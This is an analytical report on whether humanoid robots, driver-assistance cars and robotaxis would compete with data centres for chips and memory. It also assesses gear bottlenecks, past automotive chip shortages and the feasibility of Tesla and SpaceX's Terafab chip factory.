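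These figures leave out the computing used to train the video and language models that robot models are built on. They also come from a field that has been short of data, and developers would probably train much larger models if they had more data. Even then, a company can train a model once and copy it to every robot, so a robot model as large as Grok 4 would add about as much training demand as one more Grok 4, however many robots ran it.

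### Gears and factories

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an April study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly factories could increase production of humanoids if the software problem were solved and everyone wanted one. It compares the world's output of each component with the number that a robot needs.

The tightest component they find is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs 6, so current output would be enough for

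3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The supply of cycloidal reducers, at 2 million a year and 4 per robot, is also enough for 500,000 robots a year. This is an upper limit, because it leaves no reducers for other machines. The next tightest limits are torque sensors and encoders, which measure force and position, with enough for 1.25 million robots a year, and planetary roller screws, with enough for 1.5 million. The supply of cameras, batteries and bearings could support far more.

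Robots with skilful hands would lower the limit on how many can be built per year, because each would need more reducers. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey. Denain and Rivière estimate that widespread use of such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Warehouse robots may not need them, since a simple gripper can do a lot with good software.

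McKinsey also sees gears as a weak point, but it is concerned about a different type. It thinks strain-wave gears, the compact type used in wrists, are harder to scale up than cycloidal gears, which more industries already use. It also points to magnets, because China has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine and process the materials for them. McKinsey sees no shortage of robot computers, only a lack of complete, safety-certified systems, and Denain and Rivière also don't list chips among the limits on humanoids.

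Gear makers can expand faster than chipmakers because gears don't need cleanrooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière think existing plans would at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Factories to assemble the robots take 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and over two years in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

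They then imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years after the surge, and 5–10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers. A separate estimate, based on how fast countries scaled up production of tanks, planes and drones in wartime, gives 10–30 million, but they trust the component counts more.

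Forecasts that don't assume a sudden surge are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million, according to GDN Online (2026). IDC's growth rate of nearly 95% a year implies only about 35,000 in 2026, but Counterpoint had already counted more than that by the end of September. Both forecasts could easily be too low if robots become more useful.

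### A billion robots a year

A far higher estimate comes from Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who argues that once robots can do many physical jobs, production could reach a billion a year within five years. The idea is to convert car factories, as countries did in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. If factories could turn half that weight into 80 kg robots, they would make

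90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots

Todd calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate and says it could take much longer. If car factories can't be converted, output that starts at 10,000 robots and doubles every year would take 17 years to reach a billion.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is in large metal parts, while a humanoid packs dozens of motors and gears into 80 kg. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead, and estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, compared with about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The humanoid estimate relies on one young factory's target, so output per square foot could improve a lot, but closing a tenfold gap would be hard.

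Components are an even bigger obstacle. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times current output. Going from 60,000 robots this year to a billion in five years would also require sevenfold growth every year. The fastest case in Denain and Rivière's wartime comparison, American synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold a year, starting from almost nothing.

The best argument for Todd's number is that AI and robots would help to build the factories. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past, an effect Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out. Capable robots would add labour when a human-run expansion would start to run short of workers. They would have less effect in the first year or two, while there are few of them, so making a billion robots a year looks out of reach by 2030, though it may not be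 by the late 2030s.

### Whether robots would take chips from data centres

In March, Patel warned that millions of humanoids would use leading-edge chips that could otherwise go to data centres, reducing the 200 gigawatts a year that EUV tools could support in 2030. The size of that reduction can be estimated from his own figures.

A million Thor-class computers need about 10,000 logic wafers. Patel's figures for Rubin imply that a DRAM wafer holds about 4,000 GB, so the robots' memory would take another 32,000 wafers. If the logic chips are on N3 by then, the logic and memory wafers together would need about 350,000 EUV passes. A gigawatt of Rubin hardware needs 2 million, so a million robots would displace a little under 0.2 gigawatts.

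The table applies this to the forecasts, comparing the robots' needs with leading-edge logic output at the end of 2025 and with DRAM output of 50 exabytes, roughly the 2026 level.

| Humanoids a year | Logic wafers | Share of logic output | Share of DRAM output | Data-centre capacity displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (IDC, for 2030) | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 GW |
| 3 million (Denain and Rivière, clearly achievable) | 30,000 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.5 GW |
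| 10 million (Denain and Rivière, plausible) | 100,000 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.8 GW |
| 1 billion (Todd) | 10 million | 230% | 260% | 180 GW |

Patel is right that robots would lower his ceiling, but the effect is small for any number that factories are likely to build by 2030. Three million robots would lower it from 200 gigawatts to 199.5. Chiam and colleagues, who work at Patel's firm, reach a similar conclusion about logic wafers. They expect supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030. Software and gears will almost certainly limit humanoids before chips do.

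Memory would become a problem sooner than logic. Ten million robots with 128 GB each would need 2.6% of DRAM output, which is significant given that Gartner put the whole DRAM shortfall in 2026 at 6.3%. If the next generation of robot computers doubles the memory again, the share would double too. Robot makers could avoid most of this demand by using 32 GB versions.

Even if robots need few chips in total, their makers might not get them, since Nvidia earns more from data-centre GPUs. That reflects a market in which few robots do paid work. One wafer can provide about 100 working Thors, or dies for about 16 Blackwell GPUs. At $3 an hour each, the GPUs would bring in about $48 an hour, which robot makers could match if each Thor were worth about 50 cents an hour to them. A robot that could replace a worker would be worth many times that. If such robots arrive, their makers should be able to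 outbid data centres for the few wafers they need, although contracts and production lags could delay the first large batches by a year or more.

After about 2030, chips could replace gears as the main limit on robot production. Gear makers can add capacity within a year or two, faster than anyone can build and equip a chip factory. If production grew to tens of millions of robots a year, gear supply could catch up with demand and chips could then run short. Tesla has a large contract with Samsung to make its robot chips in Texas, so that it doesn't have to depend on TSMC's crowded lines. It also plans to build a chip factory with SpaceX.

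## Cars and robotaxis: onboard computers and the lessons of earlier shortages

Humanoid robots use few chips in total, partly because companies will build only about 60,000 robots this year. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year, so putting the same kind of chip in every new car could take a noticeable share of chip factories' output. Few cars have such a chip today, and the shortages that have stopped car factories involved much older and cheaper parts.

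### Three kinds of vehicle

In most new cars, a person still drives, and many small chips control the engine, brakes, screens and other parts. S&P Global's *E/E & Semiconductor Service dataset* (2025) puts the 2025 market for car chips at over $90 billion, or about $1,000 per car. Most of these chips are made on mature processes, roughly 28 nm and older, so they don't share production lines with accelerators. Many human-driven cars also have simple driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. Two driver-assistance chips, Mobileye's EyeQ6 High and Horizon Robotics' Journey 6, use 7 nm processes, which are also outside the leading edge.

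Cars with advanced driver assistance can steer, change lanes and handle junctions while a person watches the road, but they need a much larger computer. Tesla and several Chinese start-ups fit one as standard, and Tesla, XPeng, NIO and Li Auto together sell roughly 3 million cars a year. Nvidia's Drive Thor, the car version of its robot chip, uses TSMC's N4 process, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride chips are also in the 5 nm class. XPeng's Turing chip and Li Auto's M100 each have 64 GB of LPDDR5X memory, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026). That is half the memory of a robot with a Thor chip, but over seven times that of the average phone.

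Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, within areas and conditions that the operator has defined. Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,488 of them at the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Tesla wants to use one chip in both cars and robots. Samsung makes Tesla's current chip, AI4, in South Korea. Tesla finished designing the next one, AI5, in April 2026, and both Samsung and TSMC will produce it (The Korea Herald, *Tesla AI5 milestone boosts Samsung's foundry hopes*). Samsung's version was ready for the factory by July, and Samsung will make it in Taylor, Texas, using its 2 nm process (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). The Taylor plant should begin mass production in 2027 (Kim, *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production*).

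Kim puts AI5's target at up to 2,500 trillion operations a second. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion, so the car chip would have a higher peak speed if both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. But a chip without HBM would spend much more of its time waiting for data.

Tesla's contract with Samsung for the following chip, AI6, suggests that Tesla plans to use it in more than cars. The Korea Herald puts the contract's value at about $15.6 billion through 2033. At $20,000 to $30,000 a wafer, that would buy 520,000 to 780,000 wafers, or 52 to 78 million chips of Thor's size. Spread over seven years, that is 7 to 11 million chips a year, several times what Tesla would need for the cars it sells, even with two chips in each car. The number could be lower, because the estimate ignores packaging and testing and AI6 may be larger than Thor, but Tesla would probably still have to use a large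 part of the order in robots or data centres.

### One large chip in every car

A wafer provides about 100 working chips of 400 mm², so putting one in every new car would take

90 million ÷ 100 = 900,000 wafers a year

That is over a quarter of the 3.2–3.5 million leading-edge wafers that Epoch AI counted as available for 2025's accelerators, and about 21% of the higher rate factories had reached by the end of that year. It is also more than twice what the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025.

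The table shows the same calculation for lower adoption rates, assuming 64 GB of memory per car and DRAM output of 50 exabytes. The last column uses Patel's estimates of how many EUV passes a gigawatt of Rubin hardware needs.

| Share of new cars with one large chip | Logic wafers a year | Share of leading-edge output | Share of DRAM output | Data-centre capacity displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
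| 3% | 27,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4 GW |
| 10% | 90,000 | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.2 GW |
| 25% | 225,000 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.1 GW |
| 100% | 900,000 | 21% | 12% | 12 GW |

The 3% row roughly matches the four companies' current sales, although not all of their cars use leading-edge chips yet. Adding a backup chip to each car would double every figure in the row.

Reaching 25% adoption by 2030 would be fast, because carmakers choose their electronics years before a model goes on sale. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025), analysts at S&P Global, found that all ten leading designs for 2028 dashboard computers and eight of the ten leading designs for driver assistance still used an older generation of memory. Even at 25% adoption, cars would displace only about 3% of the 90 to 120 gigawatts a year that EUV tools could plausibly support for AI in 2030.

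### Robotaxi fleets and forecasts

Robotaxis use too few chips today to affect supply. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles had four Thor-sized chips, a generous assumption, the fleet would have taken about 180 wafers. The world's leading-edge factories make that many in less than half an hour. Building a million such robotaxis a year would take 40,000 wafers, or about 1% of their output.

Waymo's fleet is growing, but not explosively. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). If both recalls covered every vehicle, the fleet grew by about 15% in five months. By September, Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

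Software and regulators are holding robotaxis back more than hardware is. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. Three did so on one day, three days after Waymo changed its operating rules to prevent it. California then barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

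Past forecasts of robotaxi numbers have been far too high. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Seven years later, Waymo's entire fleet is less than half a per cent of that. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reports that in October 2025 Musk expected Tesla to operate without safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and to reach eight to ten metropolitan areas, by the end of the year. When the year ended, Tesla's service was still limited to Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* says that Musk also declined to give a date for a robotaxi service in Europe because he didn't know what regulators would decide.

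These robotaxi forecasts were too high, while forecasts for data centres have mostly been too low. A company that had reserved chips for a million robotaxis in 2020 would have had almost no use for them.

A breakthrough in driving software would raise chip demand faster than a similar breakthrough in software for humanoids, because the car industry already makes 90 million vehicles a year and could add computers and sensors to some of them. Robot makers would first need gears and new factories. If a tenth of new cars became driverless and each had two large chips, making those chips would take 180,000 wafers a year, or about 4% of leading-edge output. Chipmakers could supply that with a couple of years' notice, but not within a few months.

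### What a worldwide driverless fleet would use

Three MIT researchers, Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the greenhouse-gas emissions from the computers in a global fleet of driverless cars. They multiplied four quantities:

emissions = vehicles × computer power × hours driven × carbon per unit of electricity

These were all uncertain, so they ran a Monte Carlo simulation with a million samples. They found that the computers in a billion cars, each driven for an hour a day, would match the emissions of all the world's data centres in 2018 if each computer drew 840 watts. A car that ran ten neural networks on the images from each of ten cameras, 60 times a second, would complete 21.6 million network runs in an hour.

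The study is now dated. It counted 1,400 driverless cars in the United States, the number approved for testing in 2019, and the researchers had to guess what software future cars would run. They measured a set of neural networks on a desktop graphics card and scaled the result to Orin, the generation before Thor. With 95% of vehicles driverless, their lightest workload produced about twice the 2018 data-centre emissions, which works out at roughly 1,800 watts per car. That is more than ten times the maximum draw of the robot version of Thor.

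Replacing that figure with Thor's 130 watts changes the result completely. The study assumed 1.2 billion vehicles and an average of 0.79 hours of driving a day, so their computers would draw about

1.2 billion × 130 W × 0.79 ÷ 24 ≈ 5 gigawatts

averaged over the day. Data centres averaged about 23 gigawatts in 2018, and Patel thinks companies are installing 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI hardware in 2026 alone. Electricity for onboard computers is therefore a small problem compared with data centres, unless robotaxi software needs many times more computing than Thor provides.

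Sudhakar and colleagues warned that the efficiency of computers in driverless cars might not improve fast enough to contain their emissions. They found that the efficiency of car computers had been doubling every 2.8 years. If workloads doubled every three years and driverless cars spread quickly, efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to keep the computers' emissions in 2050 at the 2018 data-centre level.

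Making the chips is a bigger demand on the industry than powering them, because each privately owned car needs its own computer but uses it for only about 3% of the day. In the study's example, 100 million shared cars driven for 10 hours a day do as much driving as a billion private cars driven for one hour, with a tenth as many computers. The number of new chips needed each year would fall by less than that, because shared cars wear out sooner. If private cars last 12 years, as the study assumes, and shared ones last four, the industry would have to build 25 million shared cars a year instead of 83 million private ones, a reduction of 70%.

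### Why driving stays in the car

A self-driving car needs an onboard computer because braking can't wait for a response from a data centre. Sudhakar and colleagues argue that driving software, unlike other AI software, can't give up speed or accuracy to save energy, because people's safety depends on both.

A car needs enough computing on board to keep driving, or at least to reach a safe place, without a network. The robots that shared a GPU could wait 1.16 seconds for a new plan, but a car at 108 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. A robot that loses its connection can often stand still until the connection returns, whereas a car that stops in a motorway tunnel endangers everyone behind it. Because the car must carry a computer that can do this work anyway, offloading the work would save little hardware.

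Sending the data would also be difficult. Eight cameras with the resolution used in the MIT study, recording 30 frames a second, produce about 10 gigabits of raw video a second. Even if the video were compressed to 1% of its size, each car would have to upload about 100 megabits a second without interruption. Heavy compression can also remove details such as a distant cone.

Companies do move work off the car when it can happen before or after a driving decision. They train driving models and test them in simulated traffic in data centres, then send the finished software to the cars. As with robots, the computing this takes depends little on how many cars use the software. Many robotaxis also rely on detailed maps that the operator prepares in advance. A voice assistant can run in the cloud, since a late answer does no harm.

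Infobae reports that remote operators also help when a robotaxi meets a situation it can't interpret, but that this doesn't always work for sudden changes on fast roads. A car can stop at a blocked junction and wait for advice, but on a freeway it has to recognise a closed lane itself, which Waymo's cars failed to do.

### The shortage of 2021

In 2021 a chip shortage reduced car production by more than 10 million vehicles, or about a ninth of a normal year's output, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S. The missing parts were mainly analog chips, which handle power and sensor signals, and microcontrollers, the tiny computers that run single functions such as a window or a fuel pump. The shortage had little to do with advanced computers. Some companies shipped cars without features such as automatic stop-start, and others halted production.

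The episode shows what happens when buyers would gladly pay many times the normal price for a part. A chip worth a few dollars was holding up a car worth tens of thousands, yet carmakers couldn't quickly get more chips by paying more. According to S&P Global's (2026) comparison of the two shortages, factories for mature processes were full, new ones took a long time to build, and a replacement chip had to pass lengthy tests before a carmaker could use it.

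Old processes were the weak point because chipmakers had little reason to expand them. A new factory would have had to recover its cost on low-priced chips while competing with factories that had already paid for their machines and could charge less. So when demand jumped, there was almost no spare capacity. More EUV tools wouldn't have helped, since these chips are made without them.

Carmakers had also lost their place in the queue for chips because they cut their orders when the pandemic began. By the time they raised them again, makers of consumer electronics wanted the same capacity. S&P Global lists these swings in orders, along with hoarding, among the factors that worsened the shortage.

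Makers of valuable robots or driverless cars could face a similar delay even if they outbid data centres for chips.

### The memory squeeze of 2026

Carmakers kept larger chip stocks after 2021, which helped at the start of the memory shortage. Chea (2026) reports in *Global auto parts makers camp out in Korea* that by February 2026 executives from foreign parts makers were waiting near Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories to ask for car memory. Carmakers typically had about 150 days of chips in stock. One Korean parts supplier was already paying 52% more for car chips than the year before.

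Memory makers favoured buyers of expensive chips over carmakers. An engineer at one of the big Korean companies asked Chea why the company would use valuable factory capacity to make cheap chips for cars when it couldn't meet demand even for expensive ones.

Sources agree that the car industry is a small customer for memory chips but disagree on its share. Chea puts car chips at about 10% of the big three memory makers' output, while Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year* puts cars at about 3% of the DRAM market. The lower figure is more plausible. If DRAM output is 50 exabytes, 3% is about 17 GB for each new car, but 10% would be 56 GB, nearly as much as XPeng and Li Auto attach to their most advanced driving chips. Chea's figure may include flash memory as well as DRAM.

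Prices rose much more than analysts had expected. In December 2025 Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S forecast that new contracts for car DRAM would cost 70–100% more in 2026. According to figures from the consulting firm Berylls in tv3.lt's *Automobilių gamintojams*, the price of DDR4, an older type of DRAM that many cars use, rose by about 196% between 2025 and 2026. The usual wait for it grew from 8 weeks to 29. That is longer than the 150 days that typical stocks last, so a carmaker that reordered only when its stocks began to shrink would run out before the delivery came.

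The extra cost per car is still small. Gasgoo reports that the memory in a mid-range or expensive car used to cost $40 to $90 and now costs $90 to $220, or more than $500 in some of the most advanced models. The average new car in the United States sells for just over $50,000, according to KJZZ's *Tariffs, diesel and computer chips are driving up costs for automakers* (2026), so even $500 is about 1% of the price, whereas memory added nearly a quarter to the cost of the cheapest phones.

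If memory added $100 to the cost of each vehicle, a company that sells 6 million a year, roughly GM's volume, would pay $600 million more. GM expects higher prices for raw materials, shipping and chips to cost it about $2 billion in 2026, according to IndustryWeek's *GM CFO*, compared with expected operating profits of around $15 billion. Ford expects nearly $2.5 billion in extra material costs, partly because of chips, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Ford nâng mức lợi nhuận kỳ vọng*. Neither company's total separates chips from steel, copper and fuel, so neither measures the effect of the memory shortage alone.

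Carmakers have mostly paid higher prices for chips and kept building. Tata Motors said it was paying more but had lost no production, while Mahindra was buying memory on the open market to build up stocks (Das, 2026, *Indian auto companies face cost pressures amid AI-led chip shortage*). Ford and GM have signed long-term supply agreements with Micron. Levin's *The AI Boom Is Making Ordinary Car Parts Harder To Get* reports that the electric-car maker Rivian now spends an "enormous amount of time" planning its memory supply.

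If memory becomes scarcer, carmakers will probably build fewer cheap cars instead of removing features from expensive ones, according to S&P Global's *What the DRAM chip shortage really means for OEM strategy in 2026* (2026). Cheap cars need little memory, but they also earn little profit. Removing features is difficult because regulations require some driver-assistance functions and buyers choose expensive cars partly for their screens and software.

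### Old memory and other basic parts

For carmakers, the age of the memory may matter more than its price. Memory makers want to stop producing DDR4 and its low-power version, LPDDR4, and move to newer types. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S predicted that supplies of both for cars would dry up rapidly from 2028, whatever carmakers offered to pay.

Micron has since made that outcome less likely. It is spending over $2 billion on a factory in Virginia and plans to quadruple DDR4 production there, with the first approved output due by the end of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. But of the three big makers, only Micron has publicly committed to keep making the older memory for cars. Samsung may stop in early 2027, and SK Hynix has announced nothing beyond 2026. Carmakers that switch to LPDDR5 will get memory that will be made for longer, but they will compete for it with makers of phones,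 robots and AI servers.

Other basic parts are starting to run short too. The heads of Nexperia and STMicroelectronics, which supply simple car chips, say factories are moving capacity from mature chips to products for AI data centres, according to InsideEVs' *The AI Boom Is Creating A New Supply Chain Headache For Automakers*. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, but some of their customers report the same thing. Aumovio, which makes sensors and electronics for BMW and Ford, expects its chip costs to "explode" in 2027. Rivian has trouble finding the glass fibre used in circuit boards, and even capacitors now need planning.

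The clearest loss of production so far looks more like the 2021 chip shortage than a memory shortage. On 2 November Stellantis said that missing components for engine control units had disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy and reduced October sales (Yang, 2026, *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy*). The company warned that the problem could last into December. tv3.lt reports that one missing component was enough to disrupt production of the Pandina, Italy's best-selling car. BMW has also changed or cancelled shifts at three factories because of late parts, though it hasn't said which parts or whether they include chips. Stellantis hasn't linked its missing component to AI. If AI demand did cause the delay, the part affected was a cheap one for an ordinary engine rather than a driving computer.

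## Tesla and SpaceX's plan to build their own chip factory

Tesla is building a chip factory with SpaceX, whereas most carmakers have responded to chip shortages by holding larger stocks and signing long-term contracts. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, calls the factory Terafab, after its goal of making a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of new computing hardware every year. It hasn't made a chip yet, so for now it mainly shows how many chips one very large buyer says it will need and how much it is willing to spend.

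### From an argument to a building site

Musk argued for the factory at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, saying that even his suppliers' best-case output would not be enough. He announced Terafab on 21 March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*, he planned to put logic, memory, packaging and testing in one building. The building would also make masks, the plates whose patterns lithography machines project onto wafers. Engineers could then make a chip, test it and correct the mask without shipping wafers between sites.

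Intel joined on 7 April. In May, SpaceX told Grimes County, north-west of Houston, that it would invest $55 billion there and perhaps as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The August plan had a first phase of $16.8 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Work on that phase began in October, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*

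A smaller research factory at Tesla's site in Austin comes first. Musk hopes to make a test chip there in May or June 2027 and to start volume production in the third quarter of 2028, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. He put "big error bars" on the 2028 date. On 3 December Tesla gave the date for volume production as late 2028, which would be about two years after construction began on the main site. Leading-edge logic factories in the United States can take three years or more.

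The test chip will contain SRAM, a simple kind of memory that chipmakers often use to refine a new process. A working test chip would show that the research factory can print circuits, but not that the main factory can make millions of good chips at a reasonable cost.

Spending so far is small compared with the plan. Musk expects Terafab to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on equipment by early 2028, and probably over $100 billion in the long term, according to Mynet's *Elon Musk, Terafab için tarih verdi* (2026). Tesla and SpaceX have not decided how to split the cost. In October, Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from over $25 billion to about $20 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026). Tesla didn't say what it was cutting, so Terafab may be unaffected. SpaceX has a larger budget, with $278 billion planned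 for 2027, but most of that could go on data centres that use other companies' chips.

### How many wafers a terawatt needs

In November, Terafab was informally telling equipment makers it wanted to process a million wafers a month after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. About 700,000 would be for memory and just over 300,000 for logic. The total is 40 times the planned output of Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that is also new to leading-edge chips, according to Newspim, which cites Nikkei.

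It is still far too few for a terawatt. At Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin hardware, a terawatt a year needs

1,000 × 55,000 = 55 million wafers a year, or about 4.6 million a month

for the main logic chips alone. The same hardware needs 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt.

| Wafers a month | Needed for a terawatt a year | Planned after 2032 | What the plan could support |
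|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 4.6 million | 300,000 | 65 GW a year |
| Memory | 14.2 million | 700,000 | 49 GW a year |

Memory would limit Terafab to about 49 gigawatts a year, or about 5% of its one-terawatt goal. That is still about twice what the whole world is installing in 2026.

Terafab plans to use a 2 nm process, but this doesn't help much with a goal measured in watts. A newer process does more computation per watt, but a square millimetre of busy AI chip still draws roughly one watt. If Terafab wasted no silicon and logic chips used all the power, every square millimetre would have to draw about 4 watts for 300,000 logic wafers a month to reach a terawatt.

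Chips designed for robots would widen the gap. A million Thor-sized chips take about 10,000 logic wafers and draw at most 0.13 gigawatts, or about 77,000 wafers per gigawatt at that maximum. Making a terawatt of them a year would take 6.4 million logic wafers a month.

Chips for space could narrow the gap. Musk wants them to run hotter than chips on Earth so that satellites can carry smaller radiators. A radiator in space sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so raising it from 60°C to 90°C cuts the area needed by about 29%. This makes the satellite lighter, but the number of wafers needed falls only if each chip also draws more power. Patel estimates that doubling a chip's power might make it 20% faster. A terawatt of such chips would take 2.3 million logic wafers a month, still over seven times the plan, and would do only as much computing as 600 gigawatts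 of ordinary chips.

The budget also looks too small, even for a million wafers a month. At Patel's figures for EUV passes and tool speed, that output would need about 180 to 190 EUV tools. At $300–400 million each, they would cost $54–76 billion, or about 45–64% of the $119 billion in the county filing. That excludes Terafab's buildings and all its other machines.

### The claims about need

Musk said in March that the world makes about 20 gigawatts of AI hardware a year, or 2% of what his companies will eventually need. The first figure is reasonable, since Patel estimates 20 to 30 gigawatts for 2026. The 2% is 20 gigawatts divided by Musk's goal of a terawatt a year, so it reflects the size of his goal and isn't separate evidence of a chip shortage. At Patel's cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, building a terawatt of data centres on Earth every year would cost $50 trillion a year,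 roughly half of today's world output. Data centres in space would have to be far cheaper for anyone to buy that much.

Reports of the March event also give different units for Terafab's output. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together* (2026) gives it as 100–200 billion chips a year for use on Earth. Tom's Hardware quotes Musk as saying 100 to 200 *gigawatts* a year, and Notebookcheck also uses gigawatts. "Billion" is almost certainly a mistake. Terafab's logic wafers would yield about 360 million Thor-sized chips a year, and its memory wafers would add only about 17 billion dies even at 2,000 per wafer.

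New Atlas' *Elon Musk's next moonshot* gives a third figure, several billion AI chips a year. That is consistent with 100 to 200 gigawatts if each chip draws about 40 watts, which is plausible for a chip in a robot. But it is about ten times what the planned logic wafers could supply.

Most of the factory's chips would be used in space. The Tech Portal reports a split of 80% for space and 20% for Earth, while Musk has also given a split of about 75% for spacecraft and 25% for Optimus robots. A quarter of the logic wafers would be enough for 90 million robots a year, at one Thor-sized chip each. Tesla's production line in Fremont, California, is meant to reach one million robots a year, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026), and Musk expects that getting close to that rate will take at least another year.

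### What Tesla has already ordered

Tesla's contract with Samsung is better evidence of what Tesla needs, because Tesla has promised to pay for the chips. The contract was worth about $16.5 billion through 2033 when it became public in July 2025. (The Korea Herald later gave a lower dollar figure, probably because Samsung disclosed the value in won.) That would buy roughly 6,500 to 10,000 wafers a month over seven years, or 2–3% of Terafab's planned logic output. Musk called the $16.5 billion a bare minimum and said the true amount would probably be several times higher, but five times as much would still buy only 11–16% of that output.

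The Samsung contract seems large enough for the robots and cars Tesla plans to make this decade. A million robots with one large chip each, plus the roughly two million cars Tesla now sells a year with two each, would need 5 million chips. At $16.5 billion, the contract should provide about 8 to 12 million chips a year if the chips are the size of Thor. Terafab could make 5 million in about five days at its planned rate.

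Musk says Terafab will be extremely important for scaling up Optimus and may even be necessary. For logic chips, that would be true only if Tesla made tens of millions of robots a year, or if Samsung failed to deliver. The need for Terafab comes almost entirely from data centres, mostly orbital ones that don't exist yet.

Musk's AI companies are aiming for 13 gigawatts of computing in total by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Their plans include a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs. The 13-gigawatt total is similar to OpenAI's expected 12 gigawatts, but a terawatt a year would mean adding about 77 times that total every year.

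### Why Musk might be right to build it

A company with its own factory doesn't have to outbid Nvidia for wafers. This could help a robot maker a lot, since Nvidia has reason to favour data-centre GPUs when wafers are short. Mujtaba's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist if the Foundry* reports Musk saying that his companies will remain TSMC customers, but that TSMC alone can't meet their demand.

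However, Terafab wouldn't remove that competition. Optimus would still share a factory with a much larger data-centre customer, SpaceX, because 75–80% of output would go to space. Musk could decide how to divide the chips, but making more for robots would still leave fewer wafers for satellites.

Memory is a better reason to build Terafab, because past losses have made established memory makers slow to add factories. According to UDN's *馬斯克開金口 Terafab明年6月試產首顆測試晶片*, Musk says established chipmakers avoid risk because they have so much capital tied up, and that Terafab will take risks and improve quickly. He calls this a hypothesis his team still has to prove. His argument is more convincing for building cleanrooms early than for making good chips, because each test of a new process still takes a long time.

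The plan may also be useful to Musk even if he never finishes the factory. A large customer that can credibly threaten to make its own chips gives TSMC, Samsung and Micron a reason to expand, and Musk has said he wants them to do so "as quickly as they can".

### Why it might fail

Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has made leading-edge chips. Andrew Percoco, an analyst quoted in w.media's *Musk unveils “Terafab” chip venture spanning Tesla, SpaceX, and xAI*, called the project risky because they would have to build the expertise from scratch. Terafab's initial target is 100,000 wafers a month. Rapidus, another newcomer to leading-edge chips, plans to start with 6,000 and grow to 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

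Inexperience would lower Terafab's yield. At a 70% yield, a wafer provides about 100 working chips of Thor's size. With three times as many defects, the simple yield model used earlier gives a 34% yield, or 49 working chips. Terafab could then meet its wafer target but make only about half as many working chips as TSMC would from the same number of wafers.

Intel could supply some of the missing knowledge. But the two sides have not said how they would work together, and Intel has not publicly committed to staying in the project if its own factories need the same engineers. Musk also confirmed talks with TSMC in October, then said that Terafab would run the factory itself, so TSMC would have little reason to teach a customer how to replace it.

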